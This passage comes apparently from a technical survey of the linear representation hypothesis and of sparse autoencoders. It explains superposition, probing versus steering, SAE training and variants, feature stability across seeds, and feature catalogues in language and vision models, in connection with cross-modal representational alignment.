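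Older results in signal processing show that about k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough if the decoder can be non-linear. Doubling the number of attributes per object therefore roughly quadruples the required number of dimensions with linear decoding, but only about doubles it with non-linear decoding. In both cases, the number of features that can be stored grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so lack of room is not an objection to the hypothesis as long as objects have few attributes.

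Alignment also requires nearly perpendicular directions, which are harder to get. Bangachev and colleagues assume that the largest overlap between two directions is well below 1/k, where k is the number of directions active at a time. In one of their experiments, the autoencoders have 16,384 directions with 128 active at a time, so 1/k is 0.008. For m unit vectors in d dimensions, the mean square of the inner products is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)). DINOv2-Base has 768 dimensions, so the typical overlap is at least 0.035 and the assumption is false with these settings. In the worst case, the other 127 active directions would add a total distortion of about 4.5 to a signal of 1. The distortion is probably smaller in practice. If the 127 contributions have random signs, they mostly cancel and leave about 0.4, which is still a lot of noise. If real objects have 20 attributes rather than 128,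 the limit rises to 0.05 and this objection no longer applies.

Garg and colleagues also show how little linear readability says about similarity. They add one large shared vector to the directions of all features, and a different shared vector to all the probes. Every feature remains readable, because each probe is still nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features. However, the feature directions are now almost parallel to each other. In such a model every object would resemble every other, although probes would find that all the concepts are there. (Subtracting the average representation would remove most of the shared part, provided that objects have about equally many attributes.)

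### Why training might produce directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, derive parallel differences from next-word prediction and gradient descent, the standard training method of making many small corrections. They assume that each word stands for a combination of yes-or-no concepts, so that "king" and "queen" differ only in gender. They also assume that a text determines only some of these concepts.

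Suppose the odds of a male word rather than its female counterpart are the same in all texts that leave gender open, whatever else the word means. Then, by the formula for log-odds above, king − queen and man − woman have the same inner product with the vector of every such text. The two differences are therefore identical, and so parallel, within the space those text vectors span. The argument's weakness is its assumption about the odds. The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but in real text a ruler is more likely to be male than a dancer is.

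The other half of the derivation concerns texts that determine the gender. After "she is a", the word "king" should have a probability of zero. Finite vectors can't achieve this exactly, so training keeps pushing queen − king further toward the "she" texts and away from the "he" texts. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent then converges to the direction that separates the two groups with the widest margin. The difference woman − man must separate the same two groups, so it ends up pointing the same way. The theorem needs simplifications (the text vectors stay fixed, and the loss covers only part of the full problem), but in simulations linear structure appeared even when the concepts depended on each other in random ways.

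Jiang and colleagues add that gradient descent tends to make independent concepts nearly perpendicular under the ordinary inner product. If this holds in large models, cosines between concepts are meaningful, even though the training objective alone doesn't guarantee it. This may be the most useful part of the theory for explaining why language and vision models align.

The derivation is about the last layer of a model that predicts words, but Lee and colleagues note that experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. They list the reason as an open problem. Bangachev and colleagues take their language-model vectors from the middle layer. DINOv2 does not predict words, so the theory covers at most the language-model side of the comparison. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either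 in all models that make the same predictions or in none of them. This could help explain why two language models agree, but not why a language model and an image model do, because those two don't make the same predictions.

Whether a model encodes a relation linearly also seems to depend on how often the related things occur together in the training data. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues (2025) found a linear map from countries to their capitals, which often occur together in text, but none from companies to their chief executives, which occur together less often. Language and vision models may therefore have directions for different attributes simply because different things are common in text and in photographs.

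### Reading a concept and using it

Linear probes have found many concepts in language models, including sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning, and the latitude and longitude of places. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the model uses it. When there are fewer training examples than coordinates in the representation, a probe can fit almost any set of labels, so only its accuracy on new examples is evidence that the representation encodes the concept.

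The direction that best detects a concept can also differ from the one that changes it. Suppose true statements raise the first coordinate of a representation, and long sentences raise the first and second coordinates equally. The best probe for truth is the first coordinate minus the second, because the subtraction cancels the effect of length. But steering along this direction, (1, −1), also lowers the second coordinate, which truth does not affect.

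Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, tested this in versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, for truthfulness and review sentiment. They built a continuous series of directions, from the plain difference between the average representations of the two classes to a version corrected for the variation within each class, as in the example. They adjusted the strength of steering so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering worked best with directions closer to the plain difference than probing did.

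*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, restricting probes to directions in which a change has a large effect on later computation. The restricted probes detected concepts almost as well as ordinary probes and steered much better, with median improvements between 17% (Llama) and 118% (Gemma). So ordinary probes pick up directions that have little effect on what the model does.

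Researchers can also interfere with the direction a probe has found to test whether the model uses it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) pairs questions that ask whether one thing causes another with questions that ask the reverse. One test erases the relevant part of the representation and checks whether the model still distinguishes the two questions internally. Another replaces a single number, the representation's position along the direction, with its value for the reversed question and checks whether the yes-or-no answer flips. The paper concludes that models can encode which thing is the cause without expressing it in their answers.

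For alignment, whether a model uses a direction matters less than this debate might suggest. Nearest-neighbour scores compare the vectors as they are, so a direction that the model ignores affects a cosine as much as one it relies on. Whether separately trained models have the same readable concepts matters more. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between two language models on neutral text and used it to carry a probe from one to the other. The probe kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probe. Steering vectors kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs of models, although nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the study's preset criteria. This is good direct evidence of shared concepts, but only for two concepts and only among language models.

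### Circles, magnitudes and prototypes

Lee and colleagues list several concepts that do not look like single directions. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that the days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in the middle layers of GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Others report spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition and for the periodic table.

If the seven days are equally spaced around a circle, Monday sits between Sunday and Tuesday. Neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.62, and days three apart have a cosine of −0.90. A probe for Monday would not reveal the circle. The inner product with Monday's own vector is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday perfectly. But if each day were a separate attribute with its own nearly perpendicular direction, Monday would be about equally unlike all the other days, whereas on the circle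 it is closest to Sunday and Tuesday. Two models that both learn the circle would agree on Monday's neighbours because they share this circular order, which a table of shared attributes leaves out.

The usual reply is that such features are linear but have more than one dimension. A day at angle θ on the circle is cos θ times one direction plus sin θ times another, which is a weighted sum. The representation as a whole is then a sum of parts, and each part lies in its own small subspace. If these subspaces are nearly perpendicular, the similarity of two items becomes a sum over features:

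⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩ ≈ ⟨s₁(x), s₁(x′)⟩ + ⟨s₂(x), s₂(x′)⟩ + …

Here s₁(x) is the position of x within the subspace of the first feature. The representation is still a sum of features, but moving along a direction no longer strengthens a concept, because no point on the circle represents Monday more strongly than Monday's own point.

The reply works for circles, but the explanation of alignment then requires two models to match in the shape of each feature as well as in which features they assign to an object.

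The reply does not work for codes based on magnitude. Lee and colleagues report that Csordás and colleagues (2024) found "onion" representations in GRUs, small recurrent networks that read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running vector. In these codes, the size of a token's contribution to the vector, rather than its direction, indicates the token's position in the sequence. As a simplified example, suppose each token is +1 or −1, and two tokens are stored as one number, the first plus 0.1 times the second. The four possible values are −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1, and the second token is −1, +1, −1 and +1 respectively. No single threshold separates the values where the second token is +1 from those where it is −1, so one must work out the first token before reading the second. The GRU result proves that training can produce codes that linear probes cannot read, but it is only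 weak evidence about Llama or GPT-2, which have a different architecture.

The challenge most relevant to cross-modal alignment concerns DINOv2, because so many of the measurements use that model. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues (2025) propose that concepts in DINOv2 are regions built from prototypes. On this view, a concept applies to an item to the extent that the item lies near certain typical points, and moving far enough in any direction leaves the region. Lee and colleagues list a related account by Walker and colleagues (2025), which describes handwritten digits in DINOv2 by their closeness to central points.

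Cosine similarity is hardly any use for distinguishing prototypes from directions. For vectors x and p of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2⟨x, p⟩, so the closer x is to the prototype p, the further it lies along the direction p. The two accounts differ in how concepts combine. If a representation is a weighted average of prototypes, the weights must add up to 1, so an object can only gain some of one concept by losing some of another. If it is a sum of attributes, the weights don't have this constraint, so a bridge can become a tourist attraction without becoming less of a bridge.

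### What would refute "approximately linear"

Lee and colleagues argue that the hypothesis in its common form cannot be refuted. If it claims only that some concepts are directions, a defender can dismiss any counterexample as a concept it doesn't cover. Elhage and colleagues themselves note that one can view non-linear codes as linear ones "with more exotic features". The survey's remedy is to specify the model, layer, concept, data and permitted error in advance. The claim then fails if no linear probe stays within that error. That the model uses the concept is a separate claim, and testing it requires an intervention.

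A probe's accuracy can depend on how the concept is defined. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move were right 99% of the time. The second result is a real discovery about the model, but it also shows how researchers can respond to a failed test by searching for a description that passes.

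A fair test of the sparse sum would use objects with known attributes. It would involve estimating the directions from some combinations of attributes, predicting the representations of combinations held back, and measuring the error. Guo and colleagues (2025) did something like this for attributes such as gender, age and occupation, and found that sums predicted new combinations better with the true labels than with shuffled ones. This is a weak test, because a sum that captures only a small part of the vector can pass it.

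The theory of alignment sets a higher standard. Bangachev and colleagues' guarantee for neighbourhoods requires the error to be at most a third of the vector's length, which means the squared error can be at most about 11% of the squared length. If the best sparse sum had a larger error on new combinations, the guarantee would not apply. If a method that allowed attributes to interact then predicted the same representations well, that would be evidence against the additive account itself.

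The number of directions and the number active at once must also stay fixed, since a dictionary with one direction for every object would fit perfectly without explaining anything. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proves that if a sparse sum is exact and the data contain every combination of features, any other efficient dictionary must use at least twice as many features for some inputs. A dictionary is efficient if shrinking it would lengthen its descriptions. Two equally economical dictionaries that both rebuilt the representations exactly, but with different features, would therefore count against this version of the hypothesis. Real dictionaries are never exact, so in practice the comparison depends on how much error one tolerates.

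## How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features from a model's representations, without labels or a predefined list of attributes. The features also depend on the SAE's size, settings and random initialization, so much of the research on SAEs is about how much the features reflect the model rather than the SAE.

### One input, step by step

An SAE consists of two matrices and two bias vectors. The encoder matrix W_enc has one row of weights for each feature, and the columns of the decoder matrix W_dec are the features' directions. Bangachev and colleagues use the *top-k* kind, which processes a representation x as follows:

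1. Subtract the decoder bias b, which starts out as the average representation: x − b.
2. Multiply by the encoder and add its bias: a = W_enc(x − b) + b_enc. This gives one number per feature.
3. Apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
4. Keep the k largest numbers and set the rest to zero. The result, z, is the sparse code.
5. Rebuild the representation with the decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b.
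6. Measure the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², and change both matrices and both biases slightly to reduce its average over a batch of inputs.

Here is an invented example with two dimensions and four features. The bias b is (1, 1) and the representation of a famous bridge is (3, 2), so x − b = (2, 1). For simplicity, each feature's encoder weights equal its direction. The feature names are only for the reader, since a real SAE has only the numbers.

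| Feature | Direction | Inner product with (2, 1) | Encoder bias | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tourist attraction | (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2. Transit infrastructure | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Little-visited place | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Famous bridge | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.2 | −1.5 | 0.7 |

With k = 2, features 1 and 2 remain. The decoder computes 2·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) + (1, 1) = (3, 2), which matches the input exactly. With k = 1, only feature 1 remains, so the output is (3, 1) and the squared error is 1. Feature 4 alone, with an activation of 2.2, would give a squared error of only 0.16. An SAE that can use only one feature per input therefore does better with a direction for famous bridges than with separate directions for fame and transport.

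### Dead features

A feature that is never among the top k is *dead*. It contributes nothing to x̂, so small changes to it don't affect the error, and training doesn't update it. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. In the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues, only 12 million of 34 million features were alive.

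A large average representation makes the problem worse, which is one reason to subtract b. Each feature's inner product with the average adds the same constant to its activation for every input. If these constants are much larger than the differences between inputs, the same k features are selected for every input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calculates that with 8,192 features and k = 64, the share of dead features then approaches 1 − 64/8,192, or 99.2%.

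Bangachev and colleagues revive dead features by *resampling*. Every 2,500 steps, until training is 80% complete, they do the following:

1. List the features that have not been active since the last check.
2. Draw a random input for each one and compute the residual x − x̂, the part of the input that the SAE currently misses.
3. Rescale the residual to length 1 and make it the feature's new direction.
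4. Set the feature's encoder weights to 0.1 times the same vector, and its encoder bias to zero.

In the example with k = 1, the bridge's residual is (0, 1), so a dead feature resampled from it would become another feature for transit infrastructure. The method reassigns dead features to what the dictionary lacks, but a residual from a single input may be specific to that input.

Gao and colleagues instead initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and add a second error term that trains the dead features to rebuild the residual. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4 representations, only 7% were dead.

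### Variants and the problems they address

Earlier SAEs for language models had no top-k step. They used ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the activations, known as an L1 penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The penalty drives most activations to zero, but it also lowers the ones that should be nonzero, an effect called *shrinkage*. Suppose an input contains one direction at strength 2, and no other feature overlaps with it. If the SAE gives that direction activation z, the loss is (2 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the activation is 1.8, and any attribute weaker than 0.2 gets an activation of zero. Because shrinkage subtracts the same amount from strong and weak attributes, it changes their relative weights and can change which items look most alike.

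Most later variants avoid shrinkage or address a problem that remained:

| Variant | How it chooses the active features | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Activations that stay positive under the penalty | Codes with too many active features |
| Gated | One computation selects features, another sets their strength | Shrinkage |
| JumpReLU | Activations above a threshold learned for each feature | Shrinkage |
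| TopK | The k largest for each input | Shrinkage, and having to tune λ |
| BatchTopK | The B·k largest across a batch of B inputs | The same k for simple and complex inputs |
| Matryoshka | Usually BatchTopK, with nested dictionaries | General features that break up into specific ones |

Gao and colleagues found that at the same number of active features, TopK rebuilds representations more accurately than ReLU with a penalty, and about as accurately as gated SAEs. But TopK uses as many features for a photograph of a blank wall as for one of a crowded street. BatchTopK lets the number vary across inputs around an average of k. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch, so an input's code doesn't depend on the other inputs in the batch.

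*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) changes the loss to add up the errors from several reconstructions of each input, for instance from the first 1,000 features, the first 4,000 and all 16,000. The first 1,000 must reconstruct the input reasonably well on their own, which favours general features, and later ones can add detail. This method slightly increases the reconstruction error.

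### What counts as success

The two basic measures of a sparse autoencoder are the average number of active features per input and the *explained variance*, which is 1 minus the ratio of its squared reconstruction error to the squared error from always predicting the average representation. Good scores on both don't guarantee that the features are meaningful, since a dictionary with one direction for every input would score perfectly.

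Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) used artificial data to test whether SAEs that reconstruct data well also recover its underlying directions. They made each 100-dimensional vector by adding up about 20 of 3,200 known directions, and gave four types of SAE the right number of features and the right sparsity. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions to within a cosine of 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

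This test is demanding because it leaves few spare dimensions. The estimate k·log(m/k) from the theory of superposition implies that 20 active directions out of 3,200 need on the order of 100 dimensions. TopK still succeeded when the directions were equally common, which proves that the information was there. The result supports Bangachev and colleagues' choice of TopK, but it also suggests that any SAE will miss many rare attributes.

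Other measures look at what the features do:

- *Effect on the model.* Researchers replace the model's representation with x̂ and check how much its predictions suffer. The 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4 preserved 98.2% of the model's performance, measured against setting the representation to zero. That sounds nearly perfect, but Gao and colleagues calculate that a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power would predict text equally well.
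- *Interpretability ratings.* One language model describes a feature after reading texts that activate it, and another uses the description to guess which new texts will activate it. Descriptions that are too broad can score well. A feature might respond only to "don't stop" and "can't stop", and a description that covers every "stop" would still catch all its activations.
- *Interventions.* Researchers replace some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model now places Paris in Japan but still says that its people speak French.
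- *Probing.* A classifier predicts a label, such as the sentiment of a review, from one feature or a few.

### Absorption and dictionary size

An SAE can score well on these measures and still divide a model's concepts in an odd way. Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, which responded to "she", "girl", "Sue" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, "Lily" had its own feature, and the feature for female words no longer responded to it. This is called *absorption*, and it lets the SAE activate one feature instead of two, because the direction for "Lily" can include the direction for "female". In *splitting*, specific features completely replace a general one, as when "punctuation" becomes "comma", "full stop" and "question mark".

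Absorption is a serious problem for the explanation of alignment. "Lily" and "Sue" share a feature in the small SAE but not in the larger one, although the model's representations are the same in both cases. If the SAE for a language model absorbs an attribute and the SAE for an image model doesn't, the models will seem to differ in which objects they represent as having it.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured absorption in features for a word's first letter, using a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. SAEs with more features and fewer active at once showed more absorption. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, and on artificial data with a known hierarchy they recovered the general features that a standard SAE had lost. But nesting doesn't guarantee that two training runs will find the same features, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*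 (2025) points out.

A larger SAE can also merge concepts into a single feature. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE may learn six features and use two at a time, such as "blue" and "square". A larger one can learn all nine combinations, such as "blue square", and use one at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and compares SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features on GPT-2 small.

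Leask and colleagues moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Features without a close counterpart in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstructions, because they added information it had been missing. Features with a close counterpart tended to make the reconstructions worse, because the SAE then counted the same content twice. Bussmann and colleagues report from this work that when an SAE's dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the larger dictionary's features represent something new. Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the directions of another SAE's features. The second SAE broke "Einstein" down into features including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

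They conclude that no single dictionary size is correct and that researchers should choose the size to suit the task. This makes the idea of one universal table of objects and attributes less definite. Einstein may have nothing in common with other physicists if the table has a column for "Einstein", but he shares an attribute with them if it has a column for "scientist". If two models are to share a table, someone has to decide how specific its columns should be.

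### Random networks and random directions

If SAE features reflect what a model has learned, they should be worse when the model has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, interpretability ratings were about as high for the random copies as for the trained models. The ratings did fall almost to chance when every occurrence of a word received a new random vector, so they can detect some failures.

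One likely reason is that text is sparse, since any particular word is rare, and a random network preserves much of this structure. Features from random networks mostly responded to one word or a few. In trained models, features from later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they represent more abstract concepts. The ratings also differed more between trained and random networks when the models were small, and other researchers had found a clear advantage for trained networks on chess games. So trained models have features that random networks lack, but an average interpretability rating can't reveal them.

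This is a reason for caution about alignment between two language models, since both receive the same words and could share single-word features without having learned anything. It matters less for alignment between a language model and an image model, because the image model receives pixels, and any structure it carries over from its input would not come from words.

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained model but made the SAE partly random. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. For the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, these SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for normal ones. They scored 0.88 on interpretability and 0.73 on interventions, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal SAEs.

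These SAEs are only partly random, since a cosine of 0.8 fixes 64% of a direction's squared length and leaves 36% for training to shape. When the researchers froze the directions completely, explained variance fell to 58% and the intervention score to about 0.6, so learned directions do matter for those two measures. In single-feature probing, however, completely random directions did as well as learned ones, with an accuracy of 0.70 in one comparison. With more than 70,000 features, a few will match almost any label by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

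### Comparison with simple probes

If SAE features are the concepts a model uses, they should make it easier to train classifiers, especially from few examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 113 classification tasks on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. It compared classifiers that used the 16 or 128 most relevant SAE features with ordinary methods, such as logistic regression on the dense representation.

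With plenty of examples, an SAE classifier looked best on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAEs to the available methods slightly lowered the average score on new data. SAEs also didn't improve the average score when there were few examples, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data, such as when it was in a different language.

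This comparison arguably favours the simple methods. They use labels for the concept to find the best direction for it, while the SAE learns its features before anyone names a concept. The sparse code is also computed from the dense representation, so it can't contain information that the representation lacks. Gao and colleagues compared single SAE features with single coordinates of the representation, and the features were clearly better. This defence is reasonable, but a ready-made feature for the right concept should have given the SAE an advantage when there were only a handful of labelled examples, and on average it didn't. Kantamneni and colleagues leave open whether SAEs help with other tasks.

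### Two seeds, one model

The most direct test of whether features belong to the model is to train the same SAE twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the data and their order the same and changed only the *seed*, the number that determines the random starting weights. They paired each feature from one run with a feature from the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with cosines of at least 0.7.

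Two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42% of them in Pythia-160M, and two with 131,000 features each shared 30% in Llama 3 8B. Chance doesn't explain these matches, because two random directions in 768 dimensions practically never have a cosine of 0.7. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's features had not appeared in any other run. Many of these features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and had no close match in the run it was compared with.

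Earlier studies had reported less dependence on the random seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), for example, described its SAEs as robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference partly to dictionary size and partly to the type of SAE, since earlier work used ReLU with a sparsity penalty.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, confirm the effect of the type. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2 and compared decoder directions only, again with a threshold of 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%:

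| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

TopK did best on the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, but it is among the least stable types of sparse autoencoder on real representations. Perhaps real representations don't have a single best sparse sum. Stability also falls as k rises, so a study that gives image models a larger k than language models may be using less reproducible features for the images. More training helps only up to a point, and in the main setting about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

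Gerasimov and colleagues also offer the best defence of SAEs. They found that removing a set of stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Stable features more often responded to phrases and broader meanings, and unstable ones to fragments of words or punctuation. Most of the stability disappeared when GPT-2 had random weights, so stability, unlike interpretability ratings, helps distinguish a trained model from a random one. An SAE assembled from features that recur across runs, after brief further training, rebuilt the representations about as well as a normal one.

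They also suggest why some features are unstable. In an artificial dataset with 32 dimensions, they placed 20 of 100 true directions in a single plane. Sparse autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run but those 20 in only about a quarter of runs, because a crowded plane allows many equally good choices of direction. They argue that unstable features in real models behave the same way, with different runs producing different directions within the same region. The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker, because the unstable features span a region with an effective dimension about 60% of that of the whole space, and two unrelated regions of that size would also overlap a good deal.

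Two features with similar directions may have different effects on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore proposes removing each feature of a matched pair and comparing the changes in the model's output. In DINOv2, the share of pairs that pass this test rises from layer 6 to layer 11.

### A reference level for comparing models

The agreement between two SAEs trained on the same model with different random seeds indicates how much agreement to expect between two models with identical representations. Suppose 20% of the features from a language model have a counterpart in an image model. If two SAEs on the language model share 90% of their features, the language and image models have little in common. If the two SAEs share only 30%, then 20% is two thirds of what identical representations would produce. Shuffling the captions gives the level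 of agreement to expect between unrelated models.

Agreement between two models and agreement between two seeds must be measured with the same score. Cosine similarity between directions from two different models is not meaningful, so their features have to be matched by the items that activate them, and features from the two seeds should be matched in the same way. If the score is nearest-neighbour overlap, the seed comparison would use the overlap between the two seeds' sparse codes. The two SAEs must also start from different weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in the public Gemma 2 collection began from the same seed, which may have inflated the agreement others found between its layers.

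This reference level can be well below 1 even if both SAEs rebuild every input perfectly. In the example with the bridge, suppose that a second SAE has the same four directions but a different encoder, and that its feature for transit infrastructure is dead. It can rebuild the bridge from "tourist attraction" and "famous bridge", since 0.67·(1, 0) + 1.67·(0.8, 0.6) = (2, 1). Now add a tunnel at (0, 1), after subtraction of the bias:

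| | Code in the first SAE | Code in the second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (0.67, 0, 0, 1.67) |
| Tunnel | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1.33, 1.67) |
| Cosine between bridge and tunnel | 0.45 | 0.73 |

Both SAEs reconstruct every item exactly, using at most two features per item. The dense representations of the bridge and the tunnel have a cosine of 0.45, but their codes in the second SAE are much more similar. With more items, such differences would change which neighbours are nearest. Two models with identical representations could therefore appear to represent things differently once each has its own SAE.

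## Object and attribute features found in language and vision models

Researchers have catalogued features in many models. The explanation of why language and vision models align depends on features for properties that many objects share, such as "striped" or "red", but the usual methods for naming and scoring features work better for kinds of object than for these properties.

### Features in language models

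Bricken and colleagues showed in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that SAEs can find interpretable features in a small language model, and Templeton and colleagues did the same in Claude 3 Sonnet a year later. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature also responds to pictures of the bridge, although they trained the SAE only on text. So the link between the word and the picture must already have been in Claude, which had been trained on images as well as text.

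Features in language models can represent particular things, such as the bridge, or properties that things share, such as "tourist attraction". There is no list of correct answers to check these features' names against.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, used pictures to name text features. They trained an SAE on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written prompts, and then did the following:

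1. Find the features that respond to nouns, adjectives or adverbs in image captions. Only about 10% did.
2. For each of these features, generate images from the same prompts with and without the feature amplified.
3. Ask a multimodal language model which keywords distinguish the two sets of images.
4. Use the dominant keyword as the feature's label.

The labels included objects ("bird"), attributes ("elderly", "neon"), combinations ("blonde hair") and vaguer ideas ("creative expression"). To check the labels, Olson and colleagues measured CLIP's cosine similarity between images and prompts. Amplifying a feature lowered an image's similarity to its original prompt from 0.264 to 0.216. Adding the feature's label to the prompt raised the similarity only to 0.228, so the labels describe only a small part of what the amplification changed. In the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, many features had no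 clear meaning.

### A score for features that respond to one thing

A feature is *monosemantic* if it responds to a single concept. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure this without naming the concept. They take a large set of images and rescale the feature's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, supplies the cosine similarity s between every two images. The score is the average similarity, weighted by how strongly the feature responds to both images:

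score = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

where aₙ is the activation for image n and the sums run over all pairs of different images. (The formula in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but the reported scores are only possible with this version.) If a feature responds fully to two photographs of koalas with a cosine of 0.9, and to nothing else, it scores 0.9. If it responds just as strongly to a ruler that has a cosine of 0 with both koalas, the score falls to 0.3.

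Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP's image encoder. The best feature of each SAE scored between 0.57 and 1.00, while the single coordinates of CLIP's own representations all scored about 0.01. However, these SAEs used about 20 features per image, and their average feature scored at most 0.23. The comparison with single coordinates is also less informative than it looks, because a coordinate typically varies around some middle value. After rescaling, most images then get an activation near 0.5, so every pair has a similar weight and the score is close to the average similarity of all the images, whatever the coordinate represents. This probably happened here, since the coordinates' scores had a standard deviation of only 0.0003. When similarity was measured with a version of CLIP instead of DINOv2, the coordinates all scored about 0.48 and the average SAE feature scored 0.50–0.63.

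The score agrees fairly well with human judgement. In 1,000 comparisons, people saw the 16 images that most activated each of two features and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They chose the higher-scoring feature about 80% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and over 90% when they differed by more than 0.8.

But neither the score nor the question put to people is suited to attributes. A perfect feature for "red" would score low because it would respond to images that are not similar, such as red cars, red birds and red dresses. Of the two top-scoring features that Pach and colleagues show, one responds to close-ups of koalas and the other to hockey.

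The scores also rose as the SAE used fewer features per image. With 50 active features, the average score was 0.07 and the SAE explained 75% of the variance. With only one, the average score was 0.37 and the SAE explained 31%. An SAE that uses one feature per image can only sort images into groups that look alike, because describing an image as a combination of attributes takes more than one feature. A high monosemanticity score is therefore good evidence that a feature responds to one kind of image, but not that the SAE has found shared attributes.

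### Checking features against known categories

WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, provides a more objective standard. It places the 1,000 classes of ImageNet in a hierarchy, in which a Pembroke corgi is a kind of corgi, which is a kind of dog. Olson and colleagues trained SAEs on 40 layers of DINOv2 and listed the classes that activate each feature. They then found the smallest WordNet group that contains all these classes and calculated the feature's *coverage*, the share of the group's classes that activate it. A feature activated by three of the four classes in a group has a coverage of 0.75.

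Across all layers, 479 of about 490,000 features had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the 61,440 original coordinates. In layer 36 alone, 90 features exactly matched a group of several classes, including whales, woodwind instruments, warships, and sharks and rays. DINOv2 learned from images without captions or class labels, so these groups must come from the images. This is better evidence for the explanation of alignment than anything from CLIP, which learned from captions and could have picked up groups such as whales from language.

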